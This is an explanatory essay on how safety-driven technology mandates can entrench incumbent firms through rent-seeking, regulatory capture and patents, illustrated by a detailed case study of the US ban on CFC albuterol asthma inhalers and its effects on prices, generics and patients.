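# How safety-motivated technology mandates can entrench incumbents and raise costs

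## How a safety rule can shift money between firms

At the end of 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended the sale of albuterol asthma inhalers that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. This took cheap generic inhalers off the market, and the replacements, which used hydrofluoroalkanes (HFAs), were all patented. Patients paid more for the same drug, and much of the difference went to the few companies that held the patents.

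Governments often require firms to change technology to protect safety, health or the environment, and such rules have prevented a great deal of harm. They also change which firms can sell which products, and at what price. A firm that owns the new technology, or can easily afford the switch, may end up richer. Most of the terms for this effect come from economists writing in the 1970s and 1980s.

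### Mandates and performance standards

A technology mandate requires a particular technique or bans the existing one, so firms must switch. A performance standard sets a result and lets the firm choose how to reach it. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the example of petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. With one target for the whole plant, managers could have achieved the same total reduction for much less money by cutting most at the stacks where it was cheapest.

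A mandate can also miss its purpose because it specifies a device rather than a result. The catalytic converters on American cars needed unleaded gasoline, which cost more than leaded. Some drivers used leaded anyway, which ruined the converters. According to Yandle, their cars then polluted more than they would have with slightly modified engines and no converters.

US law tends to favour performance standards. OMB's *Revised Circular A-119* (2020), guidance from the White House budget office, cites a statute under which agencies must base standards on performance criteria rather than design criteria "when appropriate". The statute concerns foreign trade, so one reason for the preference may be that a design rule can easily shut out a competitor who builds the product differently. This tactic dates back at least to the thirteenth century, when, Yandle notes, London's weavers obtained a clause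 in Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the realm to match London's dimensions.

Regulators have decent reasons to choose mandates. An inspector can see whether a device is there, while measuring a result takes instruments, time and argument. Yandle, who had reviewed proposed rules for the federal government, came to believe that regulators were trying to minimise their own mistakes, their enforcement work and the annoyance they caused legislators with an affected industry back home. A performance standard that only one known technique can meet also works as a mandate, and it benefits the owner of that technique just as much.

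### Why firms might want a costly rule

Economists use the word rent for income above what a firm needs to keep supplying its product. If a company would keep selling at $15 but gets $40 because nobody else is allowed to sell, it collects a rent of $25 on each unit. Rent-seeking is spending effort to win rents through rules instead of through better or cheaper products.

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This claim has been disputed ever since. He reasoned that a powerful industry would prefer limits on entry to cash because a subsidy would attract new firms. Oil refiners, for example, would have to share a subsidy with every new refiner, whereas a limit on entry would protect the existing firms. He therefore expected any industry with enough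 political power to try to control entry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler tested his theory on the truck weight limits of 48 US states in the early 1930s. Heavy trucks damaged roads, but trucks were also taking short-haul freight from the railways. States allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farms had more trucks, where the railways' average haul was longer (so that trucks threatened them less), and where more of the highways had a good surface. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. This fits his theory, but legislators who cared only about protecting the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks where the surfaces were better. Road protection does not so easily explain the rules in Texas and Louisiana, where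 trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry 7,000 pounds, while trucks that served only one could carry 14,000.

Regulatory capture is the usual name for what Stigler described, in which a regulated industry steers rules or regulators toward its own benefit and away from the public's. Stigler's article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Capture doesn't require bribery. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a paper on comparing AI policies, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) mention subtler routes, such as expertise that regulators lack, staff who move between agency and industry, and influence over the agenda.

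But firms within an industry do not all want the same thing, because a firm can gain from a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs the firm itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983) describe this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Contracts and boycotts can serve the same purpose. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can raise its own price at once, even if the rivals stay in business, whereas a firm that tries to ruin them by selling below cost loses money now and hopes to recover it later. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

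Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Suppose a rule raises costs for all of them. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, it gains whenever the market price rises by more than its own average cost. The price rise depends on what happens to the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. For small changes the model implies:

price rise = (rise in fringe's marginal cost) × (1 − s)e / [(1 − s)e + d]

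Here s is the dominant firm's market share, e is the elasticity of the fringe's supply, and d is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. If the dominant firm has 60% of the market, both elasticities are 1, and the rule adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost, the price rises by about $2.86. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If d is instead 0.2, which might suit a medicine that people can hardly do without, the price rises by about $6.67, so the dominant firm can gain even with a much larger increase in its own average cost.

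Salop and Scheffman add that a rule can raise the whole industry's profits even if it raises every firm's costs equally. This requires barriers that keep new firms out, demand that barely responds to price, and marginal costs that rise by more than average costs. A firm's complaint that it also bears the cost of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule reduces its profits.

### The same bill for a large firm and a small one

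That model deals with costs that grow with output. Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the earlier theory generally did too. Many safety rules impose fixed costs. A test, an audit or a compliance office costs about the same however much the firm sells. The firms in the table are invented, and each keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before the rule.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
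| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the rule | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Fixed cost of $10 million, as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit after the fixed cost | $990 million | loss of $5 million |
| Cost of 2% of sales | $200 million | $1 million |
| Profit after the 2% cost | $800 million | $4 million |

Under the fixed cost, the small firm closes unless it can raise its prices or find a buyer. The large firm also loses $10 million, so it comes out ahead only if it gains more than that from its rivals' troubles. Taking over all the sales of one small firm would add only $5 million of profit. If ten such firms close and the large firm picks up half their sales, it earns an extra $25 million. It could also raise prices because it faces less competition. On revenue of $10 billion, an increase of 0.1 per cent would cover the $10 million, provided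 that its customers stay. If other large firms compete hard for the same customers, it may be unable to gain sales or raise prices, and would then not recover the $10 million.

A charge of 2% of sales takes a fifth of each firm's profit. The large firm pays 200 times as much as the small one and gains no advantage. But if the 2% is a licence fee for a technique the large firm owns, the large firm does gain an advantage. The small firm still pays in proportion to its sales, but the money goes to its competitor.

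Sam Peltzman, who reworked Stigler's 1971 theory, thinks that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour big companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Large drug companies can meet the FDA's demand for proof of safety and effectiveness far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit. Regulation can also favour small firms. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input, while the largest got 3.8%. Stigler's explanation was that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

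### Bootleggers, Baptists and patents

Yandle used laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain why rules that help a few firms at everyone else's expense are often easier to pass than one would expect. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they removed the legal competition for a day. Regulators were also content because the laws were easy to administer. Yandle came to this view after meeting industry representatives who feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of expensive rules.

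The Baptists may have been right about alcohol. A rule that both groups support may be good, bad, or good but needlessly expensive in a way that suits the bootleggers. With safety rules, the last case is often the one to look for, and patents are one way it can arise.

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. Once it expires, anyone may copy the invention. Copies of medicines are called generics, and prices usually fall a long way when several of them arrive. The original seller can try to delay this by evergreening, which means prolonging a product's market protection with later patents on its formulation, device or use. But a patent on a new version does not stop anyone from copying the old one, so the company also has to move buyers to the new version, which is called a product hop. This usually takes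 a lot of marketing, or withdrawing the old version before the generics appear, and it fails if doctors and insurers stick with the cheap product. A safety rule that bans the old version also bans its generics, so all the buyers have to move at once.

Part of the resulting income pays for developing and testing the safer version, which might not have happened without the prospect of a patent. The rest is rent, and it becomes a problem when a ban makes the patent worth far more than was needed to get that work done.

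### Transfers and social costs

Higher prices can transfer money from buyers to sellers without an equal loss to society. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $15 to a million people. A rule removes it, a patented version that also costs $10 to make replaces it at $40, and 100,000 people stop buying. The other 900,000 each pay $25 more, which transfers $22.5 million to sellers. If the people who stopped buying valued the product at $27.50 on average, society loses $17.50 for each of them, or $1.75 million, plus whatever resources firms use up on testing, new machinery and lobbying. For a medicine, even this estimate is too low, because patients who can't afford it may end up in hospital, and willingness to pay does not measure that harm.

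A calculation of net benefits cancels out transfers, so it can measure waste but doesn't show who was made worse off. Equitable Growth (2023), a US think tank, objected to an official analysis of proposed cuts to food assistance that counted billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer to the federal government. The legal scholar Daniel Hemel worries about the opposite error, that agencies may credit a rule with a fairer distribution but leave out the deadweight loss, which is the value lost when people change their behaviour in response. Both the transfer and the deadweight loss matter, and buyers can lose far more than the industry gains. By Stigler's figures, the oil quotas cost buyers at least $5 billion a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

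### When a firm's gain is evidence of capture

Every rule redistributes income, so a firm can profit from a rule it had no part in writing. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars have far too often found a firm that profited from a rule and concluded that it got the rule written. In one of their examples, the economist Kip Viscusi had observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to US limits on workplace cotton dust once they complied, and presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support would explain the rule's survival equally well.

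Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for claiming capture. There must be an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong. The policy must have moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. And the industry must have acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Wallach, in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss find industry intent hard to prove even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, their best candidate, and they accept that their test may miss some real cases.

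The test shows how much of the argument about AI rests on incentives alone. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws aimed at a particular technology entrench incumbents, and he expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave AI to general law on matters such as fraud and injury. He may be right about what such companies want, but showing that they got it and that the public lost as a result takes evidence about particular rules.

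Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. Firms can also use their influence to get rules weakened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They believe that most complaints about capture in recent decades are of this kind. So a company that fights a safety rule deserves the same scrutiny as one that asks for it.

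For the people who pay, a rule that entrenches a firm by accident costs as much as one that the firm arranged. Much of the damage depends on details that anyone can check, whatever the motives were:

- Who owns the required means? If anyone may use the technique, nobody can charge a toll for it.
- When does the old option disappear? A ban that takes effect before the new version has competitors leaves buyers with nowhere to go.
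- Are the costs fixed, or do they grow with sales? Fixed costs weigh most on small firms and on firms that do not exist yet.
- Who writes the standard? A company at the table can describe its own product and call it the requirement, as London's weavers did with cloth.
- What harm does the rule prevent? Preventing many deaths can justify a large transfer, but not the part of it that a later date or a cheaper licence would have avoided.

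## The US ban on CFC asthma inhalers

Albuterol (called salbutamol outside the United States) quickly opens the airways during an asthma attack. People with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease often carry it in a pressurised inhaler. In the early 2000s Americans bought about 50 million of these inhalers a year. About 96 per cent were generics or branded inhalers that the maker had relabelled as generics, and all of these used CFCs to propel the drug. These figures come from the FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005), the notice in which the agency announced the ban and estimated its costs.

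### Cheap generics and a temporary exemption

The FDA approved the first two albuterol inhalers, Glaxo's Ventolin and Schering's Proventil, in 1981. Both went off patent in 1989, and by 1997 four generics were on the market, typically selling for $15 or less (Wouters, Feldman and Tu, *Product Hopping in the Drug Industry*, 2022). Annual sales of the brand-name inhalers had dropped below $200 million by the early 2000s.

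The US banned CFCs from most aerosol cans in 1978 but exempted inhalers. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban nonessential products containing CFCs and left the FDA to decide which medicines were essential. In 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing CFCs by 1996. A country could request a yearly exemption for an essential use, defined as one that was necessary for health or the functioning of society and had no "technically and economically feasible" alternative. The US requested and received an exemption for inhalers every year from 1994.

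The exemption gave manufacturers time to find another propellant. 3M made the first HFA version, Proventil HFA, which Schering sold from 1996. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) launched Ventolin HFA in 2002. The product hop failed because few patients switched from the generics, which contained the same drug and cost a third as much. As late as 2004, GSK's American plant was making only about 300,000 Ventolin HFA inhalers a year.

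### Who wanted the ban

Critics usually blame the ban on the International Pharmaceutical Aerosol Consortium (IPAC), which Glaxo and seven other drug companies founded in 1989. According to Mother Jones' *Why You're Paying More to Breathe* (2011), IPAC began by looking for substitutes for CFCs and later became a lobbying group intent on eliminating the old inhalers. It spent $520,000 on lobbying between 2005 and 2010. Mother Jones and Wouters and colleagues both connect this money with the FDA's decision, but the FDA published its final rule in April 2005, so IPAC must have spent most of it afterwards. IPAC may have spent more than that, because trade groups don't have to disclose all their advocacy, but the $520,000 figure is poor evidence that lobbying produced the ban.

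IPAC's lawyer told Undark (*The Bill That Took My Breath Away*) that the member companies had not proactively sought a phase-out of CFCs or seen it as a commercial opportunity, but were responding to worldwide concern about the ozone layer. That may be a fair description of 1989, but not of 2004, when GSK, Schering and 3M all urged the FDA to ban the old inhalers by the end of 2005. IPAC also openly supported the switch. IPAC (2012) told the treaty's members that it had long favoured a "timely and effective" transition, and the trade magazine Inhalation (2022) describes the consortium as working toward one with governments, patients and clinicians.

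In January 2003 an executive of the American Lung Association formally petitioned the FDA to end albuterol's exemption, on behalf of a coalition of patient and professional organisations called the US Stakeholders Group on MDI (metered-dose inhaler) Transition. If inhaler makers paid for the coalition's work, this would be a case of "bootleggers" (businesses that profit from a rule) hiring "Baptists" (groups that support it on public-interest grounds). The FDA's notice does not include information about the coalition's funding.

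The treaty also put pressure on the agency. In 2003 member countries decided that developed countries would get no more CFCs for essential uses unless they filed a plan by the summer of 2005 with a specific end date for CFC albuterol. Nicholas Gross, an asthma specialist on the FDA's advisory panel, told Allee in *Little Relief for Asthmatics* that officials had worried about companies claiming exemptions indefinitely. The 2003 decision meant that the FDA had to name a date in 2005 regardless of what IPAC did. By Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the companies plainly had the intent, but the evidence that they caused the ban is weak.

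Some manufacturers stood to gain more than others. Schering, which sold Proventil HFA, was also the largest seller of generics. Its Warrick label accounted for 14.3 million of the 22.7 million generic or relabelled inhalers that pharmacies sold in the first half of 2004. IVAX, the other big producer of CFC inhalers, launched an HFA inhaler in December 2004. Schering and IVAX together made about 95 per cent of the CFC albuterol inhalers on the US market, so GSK had very little generic business to lose. Under the ban, Schering and IVAX would lose a product they sold for about $13 but could still sell an HFA inhaler for nearly $40.

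### What the law let the FDA consider

The FDA had laid down four criteria in 2002. To end the exemption for a drug that came in several CFC versions, it had to find that:

- at least two CFC-free products contained the same active ingredient, treated the same condition by the same route and were about as convenient to use;
- their makers had, or would have, enough supply and production capacity for patients' needs;
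- there was adequate American data on how the products had performed since they went on sale;
- the new products would adequately serve patients who medically needed the old one.

Price counted only under the last of these, and only if it was high enough to keep patients from being treated, so an inhaler that worked as well but cost three times as much could still count as serving patients adequately. The FDA called price and generic competition "major concerns". It estimated that an uninsured patient would pay about $95 more a year, and it judged that this would not force people to stop using albuterol, partly because the manufacturers had promised discounts and free samples.

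Critics of the ban objected that inhalers had almost no effect on the ozone layer. The FDA replied that Congress had told it to decide whether a product was essential, not how much good removing it would do. Other rules required the agency to estimate costs and benefits, and it did, but its decision did not depend on those estimates.

The FDA also read the law as allowing no partial exemptions. When a speaker at a public meeting suggested keeping some CFC inhalers in reserve for emergencies, the agency answered that under the Clean Air Act a use is either essential or it isn't, and that it knew of no reading of the Act that would allow such sales. By that reasoning, it presumably could not have kept the generics available only for uninsured patients.

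### The cost per tonne

The FDA took average retail prices from pharmacy sales data for the first half of 2004.

| Who paid | Generic CFC inhaler | HFA inhaler | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash customers | $19.13 | $46.32 | $27.19 |
| Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) | $15.61 | $41.14 | $25.53 |
| Other insurers | $12.03 | $38.60 | $26.57 |
| All buyers | $13.53 | $39.47 | $25.94 |

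Brand-name CFC inhalers cost $38.87 on average, only 60 cents less than HFA inhalers, so the price rise would come from losing generic CFC inhalers, not from the new propellant.

The extra cost to buyers depended on when generic HFA inhalers would arrive. The makers had listed patents that expired between 2009 and 2017, and the FDA said it lacked the expertise to judge which of them would hold. Buyers would spend an extra $2.1 billion in total if generics came at the end of 2010, and $8.3 billion if they came at the end of 2017. Both sums are in 2005 values, with later spending discounted by 3 per cent a year.

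The ban would cut US CFC emissions by about 1,200 tonnes a year, roughly 0.1 per cent of world use in 1986. World use had fallen by more than 90 per cent by 2000, so the same amount was more than 1 per cent of what remained. Even so, the effect on the ozone layer was very small. Erik Swenson, a lung specialist who sat on one of the FDA's panels, told Undark that he had asked environmental experts how much keeping the exemption for inhalers would delay the layer's recovery. He remembered the answer as roughly a week, on top of the 50 years or so that recovery would take in any case.

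Dividing the extra spending by the CFCs avoided gives the price of a tonne:

- If generics returned at the end of 2010, $2.1 billion bought a reduction of 2,400 tonnes, or about $875,000 a tonne.
- If they returned at the end of 2017, $8.3 billion bought 10,800 tonnes, or about $770,000 a tonne.
- Without discounting, buyers would spend $1.2 billion a year to avoid 1,200 tonnes, or $1 million a tonne.

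Calculating for a single inhaler gives the same result. Each inhaler accounted for about 25 grams of CFCs, including factory losses, and replacing it cost $26.

The FDA looked for research on the benefit of avoiding one more tonne of CFC emissions and found none from the previous ten years. The Environmental Protection Agency had valued the benefits of the whole treaty at about $6 trillion, including 6 million fewer deaths from skin cancer by 2165, but did not report how many tonnes had to be avoided to achieve them. So nobody could show whether avoiding a tonne was worth $1 million.

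Most of that $1 million, though, was a transfer from patients, insurers and taxpayers to manufacturers, with a share for wholesalers and pharmacies. The FDA therefore counted as a social cost only the benefit lost by people who would stop buying albuterol. It expected sales to fall by 300,000 to 900,000 inhalers a year. If the people who gave up those inhalers valued them, on average, at $13.50 above the old price (half the increase for cash customers), the loss was $4 million to $12 million a year, or about $3,400 to $10,000 per tonne. This estimate is at most about 1 per cent of the extra spending, but it leaves out any harm to health, which the FDA said it could not quantify, and assumes that HFA inhalers cost no more to make than CFC inhalers.

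That assumption is probably roughly right. The FDA reported that manufacturers charged about $3.30 to $6.40 for the most popular HFA albuterol inhalers in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, where governments held prices down, and $29 to $30 in the US. If a company was willing to supply an inhaler for $6.40, most of the American price was either rent or repayment of the development costs.

### 2005, 2008 or after the generics

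The manufacturers wanted the ban to start at the end of 2005 and said they would have enough capacity by then. They held most of the evidence about that capacity. GSK and Schering warned that they would reconsider their expansion plans if the FDA chose a much later date. The FDA noted that none of the companies had supplied construction schedules or explained its projections, and that a shortage of a drug people need in an emergency could be very serious, and it chose the end of 2008.

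The FDA also calculated what other dates would have meant. The figures below assume that generics return at the end of 2017.

| Ban starts at the end of | Extra spending | Fewer inhalers sold | Return on investment for HFA makers (2008 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | $11.6 billion | 3.6 to 9.8 million | 1.4 |
| 2008 | $8.3 billion | 2.7 to 8.1 million | 1 |
| 2009 | $7.3 billion | 2.4 to 7.2 million | 0.88 |

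The FDA saved buyers about $3.3 billion by refusing the companies' date, which is strong evidence against the view that the industry dictated the rule. The caution about supply also looks sensible, because Dooley (2006) reported in *The Beat* that some companies had already stopped making CFC inhalers while HFA ones were still scarce, and that drug stores were beginning to run short.

Patients, doctors and others had asked the FDA to wait until generic HFA inhalers were on sale. The FDA declined and gave two main reasons. It said a ban before the patents expired would reward the companies that had developed the new inhalers and show other firms that the government would protect investment in technology that spares the ozone layer. It also said that if the US kept selling CFC inhalers once it had substitutes, other countries might delay their own phase-outs, because the treaty relies mostly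 on countries policing themselves.

The treaty argument is the stronger of the two. The benefit of the whole agreement was thousands of times larger than anything an inhaler ban could add, so even a small risk of weakening the agreement would matter. But the FDA had no estimate of that risk, and the treaty allowed exemptions where no economically feasible alternative existed. Wouters and colleagues think the US could have used this provision to delay the ban further. Gross, who had supported the ban as an adviser, later agreed that it came too early. In Scientific American's *Unlikely Victims of Banning CFCs* (2008), he called the issue "symbolic" and asked for a delay until 2010, when the first patent was due to expire.

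The reward argument depends on how much reward the companies needed. Several claimed to have spent between $250 million and $400 million on development, including work for the global market and on propellant-free devices. If three companies had each spent $400 million, one year of the extra American spending would match the $1.2 billion total. A fair return has to be larger than the original outlay, because the money was spent years earlier and some projects fail, but the FDA never calculated one. It compared the returns from different dates without asking whether any of them was more than the companies needed.

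Waiting for generics would have been harder than either side realised. Gross and others expected them in 2010, but later patents, many of them on the devices, helped keep them out until 2020. Delaying the ban until 2010 would have saved buyers about two years of higher prices before they faced the same problem. If the delay had lasted until 2020, it would have released about another 13,000 tonnes of CFCs and required further production of the gas. One speaker at the FDA's public meeting said existing stocks and a Dutch plant due to close in 2005 would cover American needs only until 2008. Honeywell, which owned the plant, offered to restart production in Louisiana, but the same speaker said this would be illegal.

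### Spending and health after the ban

The FDA had expected competition between GSK, Schering and IVAX to keep inhaler prices steady or lower them. Prices did not fall, and competition between the three companies, which held patents, restrained them less than generics had. GSK had promised not to raise the price of Ventolin HFA, but only until the end of 2007, a year before the ban. Drug Topics' *FDA is considering doing away with albuterol metered-dose inhalers that use chlorofluorocarbons* reported before the ban that Leslie Hendeles, a pharmacist at the University of Florida, thought IVAX might charge around $20. By 2015, the editors of JAMA Internal Medicine were complaining of inhalers that cost more than $50, in a note quoted in OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015).

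Wouters and colleagues found that brand-name makers' sales of albuterol inhalers passed $1 billion a year by 2010, stayed there for the rest of the decade, and totaled about $15 billion between 2007 and 2021. If sales had stayed at $200 million a year, the total would have been $3 billion, so the switch probably added roughly $12 billion in revenue. This rough figure measures revenue, not profit. It includes some Canadian sales and a dry-powder version, and leaves out Proventil HFA, for which figures were mostly unavailable. It is still many times the claimed cost of development.

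Buyers' spending rose by less than the FDA had forecast. Undark used a federal household survey to compare the years before the ban (2004 to 2008) with those after it (2009 to 2013). Spending on albuterol rose from $984 million to $1.6 billion a year, in 2013 dollars, and the average cost per user rose by $71, to $208. A 10 per cent rise in the number of users accounted for only a small part of the increase in total spending. The FDA had expected spending to rise by $1.2 billion a year, about twice the increase in the survey. One likely reason for the gap is that many patients had already switched to CFC-free inhalers by 2007 and 2008, which raised spending in the earlier period.

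Insured patients paid only part of this themselves. Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* describes a study by Anupam Jena and colleagues of more than 140,000 people with asthma in 77 private health plans from 2004 to 2010. The average out-of-pocket payment per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, then fell to $21 by the end of 2010. A $10 increase in this payment lowered albuterol use by about 0.9 percentage points among adults and 0.5 among children. The researchers found no effect on hospital stays, emergency visits or outpatient visits for asthma, and no drop in the use of drugs that keep asthma under control.

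*Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* (Galbraith, Fung and colleagues, 2016) provides a cleaner comparison. When albuterol became a branded product, two health maintenance organisations (insurers that also organise care) raised patients' fixed charge for it, while two others kept the charge at the generic level. Among children aged 4 to 17, families facing the higher charge paid $6.11 more a month for each child using albuterol, while families in the comparison group paid 36 cents more. Changes in albuterol use did not differ between the two groups.

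The ban's effect on people with private insurance was therefore mostly financial, and much of the cost reached them through premiums. But neither study covered the uninsured, whom the FDA had worried about. The agency estimated that 300,000 to 900,000 fewer inhalers would be sold, in a market of 50 million. The whole reduction came from uninsured patients, who bought about 6 million a year, so the FDA was in effect predicting that they would buy 5 to 15 per cent fewer. It assumed that a 10 per cent price rise would reduce their purchases by between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. One commenter cited research on asthma drugs that implied a response twice as large as the top of that range. The FDA replied that people are probably less willing to give up a rescue drug than other asthma medicine. This is plausible, but the FDA's evidence came from small changes in what insured patients paid, whereas the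 price of these inhalers was going to more than double.

Some of the lost sales may have been harmless, since people might simply have stopped keeping spare inhalers in a desk or a car. Some doctors also thought that patients relied on albuterol too much. Paul Greenberger, then head of the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology, told Allee that patients who used up the new inhalers quickly might need better treatment than albuterol. That treatment requires a doctor's visit and another prescription, which an uninsured patient may not be able to afford either.

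The promised help did not reach many uninsured patients. GSK had committed to giving doctors 2 million free inhalers a year, but the FDA found one study suggesting that only about 5 per cent of free samples end up with uninsured patients, which would be 96,000 inhalers. Companies had also promised to donate a million inhalers to clinics. Hendeles told Scientific American that Schering-Plough and Teva, which by then sold IVAX's inhaler, had followed through and GSK had not. GSK did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

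### Were the new inhalers worse?

Many patients wrote to the FDA to complain that HFA inhalers sprayed too weakly, took more puffs to work, left powder in the throat or were hard to press. Others found them better than the old CFC inhalers. The FDA replied that clinical studies had shown the two kinds to be equally effective. An inhaler only delivers the drug to the mouth, and the patient then breathes it into the lungs. A stronger spray does not carry it there, and may leave more of the drug on the back of the throat.

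The FDA thought that clogged mouthpieces probably explained some of the complaints and that cleaning them as the label instructed should fix the problem. Hendeles agreed that the difference lay in maintenance, but told Scientific American that the new formula was stickier, so patients had to rinse the device and prime it more carefully (by firing a few test sprays into the air). He added that doctors didn't know this and that pharmacists might not tell patients.

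The new inhalers needed priming after two weeks without use. The old Ventolin and the generics modelled on it could go four weeks, but the old Proventil and Schering's generic needed priming after four days. Since Schering's was the best-selling generic, most patients probably had to prime less often than before.

Two other drawbacks were more substantial. A CFC inhaler grew weaker as it emptied, so users could tell it was running out, whereas an HFA inhaler stopped suddenly. Some patients used to test their old canisters by floating them in water, but the FDA said this was inaccurate and could damage the device. The reliable method was to count every puff. The FDA began requiring dose counters or indicators on new inhalers in 2003, according to *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols*, but it had already approved Proventil HFA and Ventolin HFA. Ventolin HFA also expired much sooner after first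 use than the CFC inhalers, so someone who needed only a few puffs a year might pay three times as much for an inhaler and have to throw most of it away. The FDA acknowledged the shorter life but left it out of its cost estimate because it could not quantify the effect.

The ban does not seem to have made asthma care much worse overall. Nearly all the insured albuterol users in Jena's data had to change inhalers within a few years, so a serious loss of effectiveness would probably have shown up as more hospital visits.

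People who bought their inhalers without a prescription lost more. Primatene Mist, an epinephrine inhaler that also used CFCs, left the market at the end of 2011. It had been the only inhaler sold over the counter, according to the American Council on Science and Health. In 2005 the FDA had mentioned it as an option patients might use if albuterol became too expensive, but left open how well it worked. The agency did not approve an HFA version until 2018, so for about seven years Americans with asthma could not legally buy any inhaler without a prescription.

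## Inhaler device patents and the next change of propellant

Albuterol itself was long off patent, so the companies that kept generic HFA inhalers off the US market after the ban needed patents on something else. The switch itself had produced plenty. HFAs required new valves, seals and surfactants (additives that keep the drug evenly mixed), and companies could patent each of them. Beall, Nickerson and colleagues (2016), in *Is Patent “Evergreening” Restricting Access to Medicine/Device Combination Products?*, looked up the patents on 49 inhalers, insulin pens and adrenaline injectors as they stood in August 2015. Four of the HFA inhalers had these:

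| Inhaler | Patents on the device | Other patents | Last device patent expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proventil HFA | 2 | 0 | December 2016 |
| Ventolin HFA | 15 | 2 | December 2023 |
| Flovent HFA | 16 | 2 | August 2026 |
| ProAir HFA | 2 | 3 | September 2028 |

ProAir is the albuterol inhaler that Teva acquired with IVAX. Flovent contains fluticasone, a steroid that people with asthma take every day to prevent attacks.

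### How a listed patent holds up a generic

A company that expects a rival to copy its invention normally has to sue, and it must persuade a judge to issue an injunction if it wants to keep the copy off the market in the meantime. Drug companies have an easier route through the Orange Book, the FDA's register of approved drugs and the patents on them:

1. The brand-name company sends the FDA a list of patents that, in its view, claim the drug or a method of using it. The FDA publishes the list without checking it.
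2. A generic company that applies to sell a copy must deal with every patent on the list. It can wait for a patent to expire, or it can declare that the patent is invalid or that its copy does not infringe, and notify the owner.
3. If the owner sues within 45 days, the FDA cannot give final approval for 30 months, unless the generic company wins in court sooner.

No judge has to find the lawsuit convincing before the 30 months begin. In its *Appellees Opposition to Plaintiffs Motion to Stay Pending Appeal* (2024), Amneal, a generic company that Teva had sued, described the benefit to Teva as preventing a competitor's launch for that period. An inhaler that sells $400 million a year brings in $1 billion over 30 months.

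The stay matters less if the FDA needs more than 30 months to review the application, because the stay and the review run at the same time. But the generic company still has to pay for the lawsuit, and the cost grows with the number of patents on the list.

### Matching the dose

A generic company also has to show that its inhaler delivers the same dose as the original. This is fairly simple for most pills, because the drug reaches its target through the blood and the company can compare blood levels. With an inhaler, some of the drug in the blood comes through the lungs and some through the stomach, because patients swallow part of every puff.

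*Pharmaceutical, Clinical, and Regulatory Challenges of Reformulating Pressurized Metered-Dose Inhalers* (Roche, Usmani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Medicines Agency (EMA) compares a reformulated inhaler with the old one. Volunteers use each inhaler twice, once after drinking activated charcoal, which stops the swallowed drug from reaching the blood. Any drug still found in the blood must have come through the lungs, so it indicates how well the inhaler works. The test without charcoal measures the body's total exposure, which matters for safety. In both tests, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the new product's average to the old one's should lie between 80 and 125 per cent.

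Chiesi ran three such trials, each with about 70 volunteers, when it changed the propellant in its own three-drug inhaler. Although the drugs and the company were the same, several of the comparisons fell outside the limits. In one, the lower end dropped below 80 per cent, and the result met the standard only after the researchers excluded two people who seemed to have used the inhaler wrongly. A generic company faces a harder task because it has to match the dose while avoiding the original's patented valve. For albuterol, the FDA recommends laboratory tests of the spray, a study of blood levels and a study of the drug's effect on the airways.

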